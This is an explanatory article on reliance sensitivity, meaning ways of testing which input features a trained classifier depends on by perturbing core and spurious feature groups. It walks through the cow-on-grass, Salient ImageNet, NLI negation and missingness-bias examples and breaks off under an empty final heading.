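# Reliance Sensitivity: Testing What a Trained Model Uses by Perturbing Its Features

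## What the measurement asks and how it works

Reliance sensitivity measures how much a trained machine-learning model's predictions change when researchers alter one part of the input and leave the rest alone. They use it to find out which parts of an input the model depends on. A model can give right answers by relying on patterns that hold in its training data but not elsewhere, and its accuracy on familiar data does not reveal this.

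Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a classifier (a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels) can learn to assign the label "cow" based on the animal, the pasture, or both. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a few photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. The service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for a cow on an alpine pasture. For two photographs of cows by the sea, its top five labels did not include "cow", though they did include "mammal" for one of the two.

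Beery and colleagues' main experiment used wildlife cameras fixed in place. A classifier of 15 kinds of animal mislabelled 19% of the images from camera sites it had trained on and 41% of those from new sites. A new site brings a new background, but also new lighting and a new camera angle. When they cropped the images to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error still rose from 8% at the familiar sites to 20% at the new ones. Something about the site affected the error, but comparing sites cannot isolate which feature was responsible. A perturbation test instead changes one thing in the same photograph.

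A feature is any property of the input that a model could respond to, such as the outline of a cow or the texture of grass. A feature group is a set of pixels, table columns, words or internal components that the measurer changes together. A perturbation is a deliberate change to that group, made by adding noise to it or by removing, shuffling or rewriting it. A core feature either is part of what the label names or determines the label. A spurious feature does neither but accompanies the label in the data, as grass does with cows. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the label, so grass would be core for a classifier of pastures. Reliance is how much the trained model's output depends on a feature.

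### Encoded, used and needed

Three questions about the grass are easy to confuse: whether the model encodes it, meaning that someone could tell from the model's internal state whether grass is present; whether the output depends on it; and whether accuracy would fall without it.

The usual test for encoding is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to predict some property of the input. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses the information that probes find. They trained linear probes for a grammatical property, erased every direction the probes had found from BERT's final representation, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. A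 probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe identified fine-grained part-of-speech tags with 90% accuracy, and erasing that information reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, while erasing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 56%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much word-prediction accuracy fell.

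Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them in the last one. When they repeated the test with the target words hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered performance slightly, by about 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for erasing random directions. So "not used" here means not used at this point in the model, for this task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the original experiments and found somewhat different numbers but the same overall pattern.

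Newer work shows the same gap, though less starkly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truthfulness from the language model Gemma-2-9B and split what it reads into separate components. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing components that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used to rank the components, the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the components that only the probe weighted heavily did affect the answers, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to what drove them. The claim that a model encodes a feature may be even weaker than these results suggest, since Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear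 Representation?* that any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, lets a linear probe succeed.

The cow classifier may encode the animal well and still classify images by the grass. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports this pattern in image classifiers that appeared to rely heavily on backgrounds. They had often learned the core features too, and retraining only the last layer was enough to reduce this reliance.

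Whether a feature is needed is a separate question, because it depends on how well other models could do without it. In *Random Forests*, Breiman considers two identical columns of a table that both predict the outcome. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, will use each about equally, and scrambling either one raises its error. But a forest trained without one of them would do just as well. In his diabetes data, one variable looked important when scrambled, yet adding it to the strongest variable lowered the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%. A common procedure is to train twice, with and without a variable, and compare the losses. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that the result depends on two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the variable. Reliance sensitivity tests whether a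 particular model's output depends on a particular feature.

### The general definition

Write f(x) for the model's prediction on an input x, and x[g] for the same input with feature group g perturbed. Then

reliance sensitivity of f to g = average over x of d( f(x), f(x[g]) )

where d is some distance between two predictions. If the perturbation involves chance, as noise does, the average runs over its random draws as well. The distance might be the absolute change in the probability of "cow". It might instead be 1 when the predicted label changes and 0 when it does not, in which case the average is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose label changes. The measurer computes the quantity once for the core group and once for the spurious group, and compares.

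The formula does not use the correct answer. A model's predictions can change considerably while its accuracy stays the same, if the perturbation corrects as many mistakes as it causes. Measures based on loss (a numerical penalty for wrong predictions) therefore capture only the part of the dependence that helps or hurts performance.

The result also depends on whether outputs are averaged before or after they are compared. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, by Datta, Sen and Zick, describes a system that screens applicants for a moving company, where gender and the ability to lift weights are correlated. The system approves 20% of women. When an analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, the share approved does not change. When the analyst randomises lifting ability instead, the share rises by 20%. This shows that lifting ability influences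 the approval rate for women and gender does not. But the rate can stay at 20% while some women gain approval and others lose it. Measuring the distance for each applicant and then averaging, as the formula above does, would detect those changes. The paper also defines a measure of this kind, which is the chance that randomly replacing one input changes an individual's outcome, averaged over individuals.

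### From an effect to a conclusion

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) give the basic reasoning behind the test in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. If a model does not use the content of an image region, adding noise there should have no effect. So if the noise lowers performance, the model uses the region.

This reasoning is valid, but it shows only that the model responds to something in the region, which may be the noise. A classifier that ignores grass could still react to a patch of static where the grass used to be, because no training photograph contained static. A photograph with static added is an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data, and the model's behaviour on it may be poor evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

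Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with a constant value, and a standard image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained the same kind of network from scratch on images damaged in the same way, it reached 63.5%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of what a network needs, and most of the original drop happened because the images were unfamiliar to the classifier. Retraining does not fix the measurement, though, because it produces a different model, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that what holds for the retrained model might not hold for the original.

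Perturbing a model's internals carries the same risk. In the BERT experiments, erasing grammatical dependency labels cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 7%, the largest drop. But this erasure deleted 738 directions from the representation, and deleting 738 random directions cut accuracy to 12%, so only about five points of the drop are specific to dependency labels.

If perturbing a feature changes the model's answer, the model uses that feature, but an unchanged answer does not show that the model ignores it. A second feature may carry the same information, so that losing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Or the model may resist the kind of noise that the measurer chose, as Singla and colleagues caution about models with high general robustness.

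### A model small enough to work by hand

Take a cow classifier with two inputs, each 0 or 1: whether the photograph shows a cow's shape, and whether it shows grass. Let it be a logistic model, which adds up weighted inputs into a score z and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose training produced

z = −3 + 2 × shape + 4 × grass.

Perturbing an input here means setting it to 0.

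| Photograph | z | Probability of "cow" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, untouched | 3 | 0.953 | – |
| Grass removed | −1 | 0.269 | 0.684 |
| Shape removed | 1 | 0.731 | 0.222 |

Without the grass, the classifier no longer answers "cow". Without the cow, it still does.

We can average these effects over 100 photographs of cows, 90 on grass and 10 on a beach. Removing grass changes nothing in the beach photographs, so the average drop in probability is 0.9 × 0.684, or 0.615. Removing the shape lowers the probability by an average of 0.222, since the drop is the same on grass and on the beach (from 0.269 to 0.047 on the beach). By this measure the model relies on grass 2.8 times as much as on shape. For the same model measured in z, the averages are 3.6 and 2, a ratio of 1.8. The flip rate is 90% for grass and zero for shape. The model does give shape some weight, but removing the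 shape never moves the probability across 0.5.

This small example shows both weak points of the inference. If the perturbation sets grass to −1, a value that no photograph has, z falls to −5 and the probability to 0.007. That is a change of 0.946, whereas properly removing grass gave a change of 0.684. The extra 0.26 comes from the perturbation and doesn't reflect how the model treats real photographs. Now suppose training had produced a different model, z = −4 + 8 × shape + 8 × grass. For a cow on grass, removing either input lowers the probability from almost 1 to 0.982, a change of 0.018. Someone who perturbed one group at a time might conclude that the model hardly uses either, even though removing both lowers the probability to 0.018.

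### Where the method comes from

In the late 1990s, researchers cited by Fisher and colleagues added noise to the inputs of neural networks to see which ones mattered. In 2001 Breiman introduced permutation importance, the version of this test that spread most widely, which shuffles one column of a table among its rows and records the rise in error. In one example, he used a forest to predict the party of 435 members of Congress from 16 votes, and shuffling a single vote tripled the error. In 2016 Datta and colleagues extended random replacement to sets of inputs and to a range of outputs besides error. Fisher and colleagues then defined model reliance as the loss after scrambling divided by the loss before. In 2022 Singla and colleagues extended the comparison of core and spurious features to images at scale, testing 42 models by adding noise to one region or the other. Chung, Han and colleagues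 (2026) introduced the name Reliance Sensitivity in *FiLoRA* for a narrower quantity, the average gradient of the model's log-probability for the right answer with respect to an internal gate on each feature group.

### What the measurer has to choose

Datta and colleagues left four parts of their measure open: the intervention, the quantity to watch, the way to compare its two values, and the way to combine results across sets of inputs. In practice there are more decisions, and the cow model shows how much one of them can change the result. The measurer has to sort the features into groups and decide what makes a feature core. The perturbation depends on the kind of data. Images and sound allow noise, blurring or replacement, tables allow shuffling, and text usually needs rewriting. With access to the model's internals, the measurer can perturb those directly. Turning the changes in output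 into a score requires choosing a distance and perhaps correcting for the model's general robustness. A fair comparison also requires perturbations of matched strength, because a cow and the field around it rarely take up the same area, and control perturbations that show what any disturbance of that size would do. If the score is small, the measurer has to decide how hard to look for a backup feature before calling the group unused. It helps to try the whole procedure first on a model deliberately given a known dependence. The measurer also has to decide what to claim, since a score describes one model's response to one kind of perturbation on one set of inputs.

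## Sorting features into core and spurious groups

Before perturbing anything, whoever runs the test has to decide which features are core. This is easy for an image of a cow on grass, because the animal is part of what the label names and moving it to a beach would not change the correct label. In other cases, these two considerations give different answers. Researchers have proposed several criteria, which differ most when applied to text.

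### Criteria for core and spurious

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) defines the core features of an image class as those that are always part of the object, and the spurious features as those that tend to appear with it but are not part of it. Fingers are therefore spurious for "band aid", and food for "plate". Untrained people can apply this criterion to a photograph, but it is much harder to apply where there is no object, as in a film review.

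A causal criterion avoids this problem by considering what would happen if one thing changed and everything else stayed the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write Z for something that should not affect the prediction, and X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

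f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change the predicted sentiment of a review. The definition applies only once someone has chosen Z, which can be hard. Suppose a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Positive reviews may get more votes because enthusiastic people write longer and more detailed reviews. They may also get more votes because books attract both kinder reviewers and more generous voters. Veitch and colleagues leave each analyst to judge whether either dependence is spurious for their application.

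Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two ways in which a feature can matter to a label y:

- Probability of necessity: in an example that has the feature and the label y, the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- Probability of sufficiency: in an example that has neither, the chance that adding the feature would make the label y.

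They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. The name of a film's director has almost no effect on whether a review is positive, so it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Word overlap between two sentences is often necessary for one to imply the other. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor", and the two share most of their words. Replacing "actor" with "teacher", "paid" with "liked", or "doctor" with "guard" in the second sentence breaks the implication, while replacing "The actor" with "An actor" preserves it. If those four replacements were equally likely, the probability of necessity would be 0.75. But many sentence pairs share their words without one implying the other, so overlap is not sufficient.

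The strictest proposal, from Gardner and colleagues in 2021, counts a single word as spurious if it predicts the label at all. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) tests this on sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review, so both are spurious by this definition. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Conversely, if negated and plain verbs are equally common in positive and negative reviews, and so are kind and unkind adjectives, then neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, even though changing either one reverses it.

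### How the criteria disagree about "not"

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote much of the data often produced a contradiction by negating the first sentence, so negation words predict the label "contradiction". Joshi and colleagues give the example "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", followed by "The differential will not grow". The correct label is "contradiction", and removing "not" would change it.

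| Criterion | Applied to "not" in this example | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the object | The label names a relation between sentences, not an object | Unclear |
| Predicts the label by itself | Negation words are more common in contradictions | Spurious |
| Counterfactual invariance | Removing "not" changes the right label, so the prediction should change too | Core |
| Necessity and sufficiency | Necessary here, but many sentences with "not" contradict nothing | Spurious, yet needed |

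If a perturbation test deletes "not" and the model changes its answer, the model has done what a competent reader would do. The fault to look for is answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, regardless of the other words. Finding it requires keeping the negation and changing the words around it.

However, changing the context brings in new features, which can distort the result. Joshi and colleagues tested two language models on pairs of sentences that share most of their words but where the first does not imply the second. RoBERTa-large, a larger and more heavily trained relative of BERT, correctly classified 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI, the inference dataset used to train it, and 56.2% from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap. BERT got 82.5% and 12.9% respectively. The HANS pairs also require an understanding of passive verbs and of words like "probably",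 which are rare in MNLI's high-overlap pairs, so the lower scores do not measure reliance on overlap alone.

Negation may not belong in the spurious group. Eisenstein points out that neither the statistical nor the causal criterion separates a negated verb from the adjective it reverses. Calling "not" spurious and "delicious" core therefore requires some further reason, and Eisenstein argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. One practical solution is a third group for features that are necessary but not sufficient. An experiment by Joshi and colleagues supports treating them separately. Erasing word overlap from RoBERTa's internal representation sharply reduced accuracy on the pairs where overlap is misleading, whereas erasing an irrelevant "!!" planted in the training data made little difference.

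### How Salient ImageNet sorts image features

Singla and Feizi avoided the high cost of drawing core and spurious regions by hand on every photograph. They had people judge 1,160 pairs of an image class and a neuron in a trained network, and used those neurons to mark the regions. Singla and colleagues then extended the method from 232 ImageNet classes to all 1,000 to create the Salient ImageNet-1M dataset.

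The procedure starts with a robust network, meaning one trained on images with small changes designed to mislead it. Earlier work found that neurons in the last hidden layer of such networks often respond to things a person can recognise, such as wires or flowers. The network has 2,048 of these neurons, so the researchers pick five for each class. They average each neuron's activation over the images the network assigns to the class, then multiply the result by the weight connecting the neuron to the class. The five neurons with the highest products contribute most to the prediction. An earlier method picked neurons linked to the network's mistakes, but that misses any spurious feature that always gives the right answer.

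For each pair of a class and a neuron, five crowdworkers then decide whether the neuron responds to the main object, a separate object or the background. They see the five images that activate the neuron most, with heatmaps of where it responds, and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly. They also see a definition of the class and three typical photographs. The altered images help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. If at least three workers choose a separate object or the background, the feature counts as spurious for that class.

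Of the 5,000 pairs, the workers judged 4,370 core and 630 spurious. They found at least one spurious feature in 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five features were spurious.

The neuron's activation map on each image then serves as a mask, a grid of values that marks where the feature is. This assumes that a neuron that responds to flowers in five images also responds to flowers in hundreds of others. To check, Singla and colleagues showed workers 15 images for each pair, including some with much weaker activations, and asked whether the heatmaps marked the same thing in all of them. Most workers said yes for 96.48% of the core pairs and 86.83% of the spurious ones, so the check failed almost four times as often for spurious features.

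This check shows that the masks are consistent, but not that the workers sorted the features correctly. The method also finds only the features that one robust network uses, and another model may depend on different ones. Singla and Feizi add that the method may miss signals with no clear location in the image, such as a person's gender or race.

### Overlapping masks and how to repair them

In the first version of the dataset, Singla and Feizi added noise to the spurious masks, then separately to the core masks, and compared the losses in accuracy. For the class "drake", noise in any of the spurious regions lowered a standard network's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise in any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5%. Across the four models they tested, the two losses did not differ significantly.

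Singla and colleagues later identified three problems with these comparisons. The two scores came from different images, because one score requires a spurious mask and the other a core mask, and most classes have no spurious mask. The spurious masks were also less reliable than the core masks. Finally, the two kinds of mask could overlap, since an activation map has soft edges and a neuron that responds to the background may also respond to part of the animal.

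Overlap alone can make a model appear to rely on the background when it doesn't. Suppose a model uses only the animal, and noise over the whole animal lowers its accuracy by 60 points. If the spurious mask covers a third of the animal, and the loss is proportional to the area covered, then noise in the "background" lowers accuracy by 20 points, and the measurer would wrongly attribute that drop to the background.

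The repair uses only the core masks. For each image, Singla and colleagues merge the core masks into one by taking the highest value at each pixel. The merged mask often fails to cover the whole object, so they dilate it by replacing each pixel's value with the highest value in the 5-by-5 square around it, repeating this 15 times. This can move the mask's edge outwards by up to 30 pixels. The non-core mask is 1 minus the dilated mask. Both scores now come from the same images, and the non-core mask is weak wherever the dilated core mask is strong.

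After the repair, the test now compares the core mask with everything outside it, including areas that no worker judged to be spurious. The core mask includes a strip of grass around the cow, so the test will miss some reliance on that grass. The test also excludes the 15 classes without a core feature.

### When a spurious feature is useful

Singla and colleagues found a neuron that apparently responds to mountains. The workers judged it core for "volcano" and "valley", and spurious for "ski", "marmot" and "Alpine ibex". So a single list of spurious features for a whole dataset would be wrong for some classes.

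A spurious feature can still be useful. A flame is not part of a matchstick, but it helps the network correctly classify one photograph in which most of the matchstick is outside the frame. In another photograph, what looks like a cloudy sky leads the network to label a fireboat as an airship. To see whether spurious features help or mislead more often, Singla and colleagues compared the images that the network correctly assigned to a class with those it wrongly assigned to that class. In 84 classes, the spurious features were more active and the core features less active in the misclassified images, which suggests that the spurious features caused the mistakes. In 17 classes, the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features helped.

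*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the core features fully determine the answer. This happens because of how a model fills in what its training data leaves undetermined.

In the smallest example, two core features determine the target, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. There is one training example, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the model learns to predict 2z₁ and gives z₂ no weight, because z₂ is 0 in the training example. With s, the model splits the weight equally between z₁ and s and predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

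At the test point z₁ = z₂ = 1, the right answer is 4. The model without s predicts 2. The model with s predicts 3.5 if α is 1.5, which is much better, but 1 if α is −1, which is worse. The model with s uses the spurious feature to fill in the part of the problem that the training data did not cover, which can make its predictions better or worse.

The same thing happened with real data, when Khani and Liang trained models on 500 to 1,000 labelled examples. Removing information about earrings from a model that detects lipstick in celebrity photographs lowered its accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy changed much more within some groups. It rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people who wore earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people who wore both. Removing terms such as "gay" and "black" from a model that detects toxic comments lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%, though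 some of these comments were toxic only because of the group they mentioned. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the drop in accuracy shrank as the training set grew.

A loss of accuracy after removing a feature is therefore not evidence that the feature was core. Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. In a second small example by Khani and Liang, two spurious features each have a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1.

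### Finding spurious features in text automatically

All these methods need someone to suggest or judge the features. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates most of this work for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task should not require. It writes each pattern, such as "the second sentence contains one of these negation words", as a line of code that returns true or false. For MNLI, it produced 625 candidates. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns left 172, and the final selection kept ten that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another.

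A pattern can predict the label in the data without the classifier using it, so two tests of the classifier follow. The screening test uses counter-examples, where the pattern is present but the usual label is wrong. For example, if negation words usually accompany the label "contradiction", the test takes sentence pairs that contain a negation word but no contradiction. It then compares how often the classifier wrongly answers "contradiction" for these pairs with how often it gives that answer when no negation word is present. The screening removed none of the ten patterns for either BERT or RoBERTa. The test cannot rule out that something else in the counter-examples misled the classifier.

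The second test uses counterfactual edits. A language model rewrites the example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model labels the edited example without seeing the intended label. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as confirmed if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points, and removing one form of word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" (the first sentence implies the second) by 15.0 points.

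Although the label depends on negation, the test can treat particular negation words as spurious because other wording can express the same meaning. It therefore measures reliance on those words, not on negation itself. In one published edit, the original sentence says that "neither" Hindu "nor" Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. The edited version says that they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The edit removes the listed word "no" but keeps the negative meaning.

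An unconfirmed pattern may still matter. The pattern with the strongest link to its label, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, failed the test for both classifiers, but the test had only 27 distinct examples, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. A human reviewer also found that only 94 of 100 edits kept the right label. When several patterns occur together, the edits usually remove them together, so the measured drop can exaggerate the effect of any one. Patterns that are hard to express in code, such as topic or style, never become candidates.

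### What a wrong grouping does to the comparison

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on a classifier of toxic comments. Seven of the ten patterns it found concerned race, religion, sexual orientation or related social issues, and most people would agree that these patterns are spurious. But the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing it lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so they probably don't belong in the spurious group.

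To see how much such a choice can matter, suppose that a classifier adds 3 points to a comment's toxicity score for an insult, 2 for a threat and 1 for a mention of an ethnic group, and that every test comment contains all three.

| Grouping | Drop when core features go | Drop when spurious features go |
|---|---|---|
| Insults and threats core, ethnic group spurious | 5 | 1 |
| Threats core, insults and ethnic group spurious | 2 | 4 |
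| All three core | 6 | 0 |

The classifier is the same in every row, but it relies mostly on core features under the first grouping, relies mostly on spurious ones under the second, and seems to have no fault under the third. Someone who believed the second result might retrain the classifier to ignore insults and make it worse. When the status of a feature is in doubt, the measurer can perturb it as its own group. Here that would give separate drops of 3, 2 and 1, so readers who disagree about what counts as toxic could each make their own comparison from the same measurements.

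## Choosing how to perturb images and sound

After choosing the groups, the measurer needs an operator, a method of perturbing one group. An ideal operator would remove the information in a region and add nothing. This is difficult with images because most classifiers need a value for every pixel, so removing the grass means replacing it with something else. Every operator therefore removes some information, leaves some behind and adds something new, and all three affect what the measurer can conclude from a changed prediction.

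### Noise, black pixels and blur

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each pixel inside the mask. Singla and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 lands between 0.25 and 0.75 about two-thirds of the time, which is enough to hide individual blades of grass. But over a patch of 16 by 16 pixels the noise mostly cancels out, and the average brightness typically changes by only 0.25/16, or about 0.016. The noise destroys fine detail and adds speckle but leaves the overall green, so a classifier that recognises pasture by its colour could be almost unaffected.

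Blacking out a region removes its colour and detail but leaves its outline and adds a black shape with sharp edges. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which removes detail but leaves the colours and rough layout. It adds fewer unnatural features, since real photographs are often out of focus, but it may remove too little. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues blurred whole photographs and could still roughly tell by eye what they showed.

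### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for the distortion that arises when a model reacts to whatever replaces the missing content. To measure it, they divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more patches. They compared two classifiers of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels and cannot skip missing pixels, so they blacked out the removed patches. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token and processes the tokens as a set, so they could leave out the tokens of the removed patches.

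On the original photographs, ResNet-50's predictions were spread about evenly over the 1,000 classes. Blacking out a random half of each image concentrated the predictions in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the network seems to have been classifying the mask.

The researchers also removed patches in order of importance, which they estimated from how strongly each patch affected a ResNet-50's output. ResNet-50's predictions flipped quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, so the loss of useful content cannot explain most of the flips. With a quarter of the image black, its new predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones. ViT-S kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing, and when its prediction changed, it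 was usually to a related class.

Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour or with random colours instead of black produced a similar bias, as did using irregular regions or other convolutional networks. Blur and very large patches reduced the bias without removing it. ViT-S also did much better than ResNet-50 when both received blacked-out images, so the transformer itself accounts for part of the difference, though dropping the tokens worked even better.

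Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks with a random half of the patches missing. Retraining helped, as it had in Hooker and colleagues' experiment, and made ResNet-50 far more stable. ViT-S hardly changed, so a transformer can usually be tested by dropping tokens, without retraining.

When a score is based on blacking out pixels, the model's reaction to the mask can completely hide the effect of losing the content. Jain and colleagues ranked patches with LIME, which estimates each region's importance by blanking out many random combinations of regions. They then blacked out the top-ranked patches. ResNet-50's predictions flipped about equally fast whether the ranking came from ResNet-50, came from a different network or was random, so the test could not distinguish the patches ResNet-50 used from patches chosen at random. When they tested ViT-S by dropping tokens instead, ViT-S's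 own ranking flipped its predictions fastest.

This can distort the comparison between core and spurious features. If a cow fills a quarter of the image, perturbing the cow blacks out 49 patches and perturbing the background blacks out 147. Since the bias generally grows with the number of black patches, the classifier will appear to rely on the background more than it does.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same problem in a vision transformer they had fine-tuned on medical scans. When they blacked out patches of brain scans, the model's answers shifted towards "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible and when they avoided the central patches most likely to contain it. So a transformer can still show this bias if the measurer blacks out pixels instead of dropping tokens. On a healthy scan, the shift reinforces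 the answer the model would have given anyway, so the missing region looks unimportant, but on a scan with a tumour it can flip the answer and make the region look essential.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged. It applies a linear formula to the model's output scores, fitted so that the damaged image gets the label that the model gave the original. For two classes, this formula has only six numbers to fit. The correction consistently reduced the bias and often worked as well as retraining. However, it may make the reliance score too low, because the formula also partly compensates for the loss of any evidence the model used in the missing patches.

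### Dropping tokens one at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) built a test for vision transformers on token dropping in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. They remove one of the 196 tokens, record the change in the model's confidence in the correct label, put the token back and go on to the next:

influence of token k = confidence with all tokens − confidence without token k

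They then compare tokens inside a hand-drawn box around the object with tokens outside it. One index divides the largest influence outside the box by the largest inside, and another does the same with the averages. If the most influential background token lowers confidence by 0.03 and the most influential object token lowers it by 0.06, the first index is 0.5. When that index is above 1, the most influential token is outside the box.

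Three transformers with the same architecture all correctly classified 26,317 ImageNet photographs. On these photographs, the maximum-based index averaged 0.64 for the model trained on labelled images, 0.68 for MAE and 0.35 for DINO. MAE and DINO had first learned from unlabelled images. Training can therefore affect how much a model uses the surroundings even when the architecture stays the same. The test also identified watermarks as influential in some photographs.

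The size of the object complicates these scores. For the model trained on labelled images, the maximum-based index fell from 0.88 for the smallest objects to 0.51 for the largest, while the average-based index rose from 0.37 to 0.64. So whether the model appears to rely more on the surroundings when the object is small depends on the index. This may be partly because of how the indices are calculated. If a ping-pong ball covers one token, the largest influence outside the box is taken from 195 others, and it may be high by chance. Kang and colleagues prefer the maximum-based index, but it needs particular care with small objects.

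Dropping one token is also a poor test of whether a model relies on a background that covers many. If 150 tokens show grass, the model can still detect grass from the other 149. Dropping all 150 together avoids this, but the gap still has the shape of the background, so a transformer could in principle infer the outline of the cow from the positions of the remaining tokens.

How an image is perturbed can change the conclusion about that individual image. Kang and colleagues repeated their test on 4,375 images, adding Gaussian noise to the core region or to everything else instead of removing image tokens. Depending on the model and the index, the two methods put between 59.5% and 79.5% of images on the same side of 1, meaning that they agreed on whether the object or its surroundings mattered more. Some of the disagreement may arise because the noise covered a whole region at once, while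 the token test removed one patch at a time.

### Swapping backgrounds

A background swap replaces the scene behind an object. The object stays, along with any fringe of the original background around its edge, and the new background may contain evidence for another class. If a classifier stops predicting "cow" when the cow is moved from a grassy field to a kitchen, the reason may be that the grass is gone or that the kitchen is there.

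*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates the swap to create training images. A detector marks the object in each photograph, a generative model fills the hole where the object was, and the program pastes a different object onto the completed background. The same steps work for testing, but the unnatural edges and mismatched lighting from cutting and pasting can themselves confuse a classifier.

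*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) describes a good set of controls for this. The researchers cut 800 objects from photographs and pasted each onto eight kinds of background, such as sky and trees, to make 6,400 composites. They also kept three control images for each object: the original, the object on plain grey, and the object pasted back onto its own surroundings. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of the originals right, 90% of the objects pasted back, and 70% of the objects on new backgrounds. Then pasting accounts for 5 points of the drop and the new background for 20. The grey version helps show how well the classifier recognizes the object without a scene, though flat grey is unfamiliar too.

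In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds taken from photographs of either the same class or a random class. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy comes mainly from whether the background suits the object.

The measurer can also remove the object and test the model on the background alone. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) does this with models that should identify individual jaguars by their coat patterns. Blacking out the jaguar leaves a hole whose outline reveals the animal's pose and how the camera framed it, so the researchers fill the hole with plausible scenery from an image generator. They divide the model's score on these filled-in backgrounds by its score on the animal alone. A lower ratio means less reliance on the surroundings. They also report the ratio with the hole left in, which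 shows how much the outline can add to the score. Generated scenery needs checking because generators sometimes add unwanted objects, as *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) points out.

### Editing one attribute with a generative model

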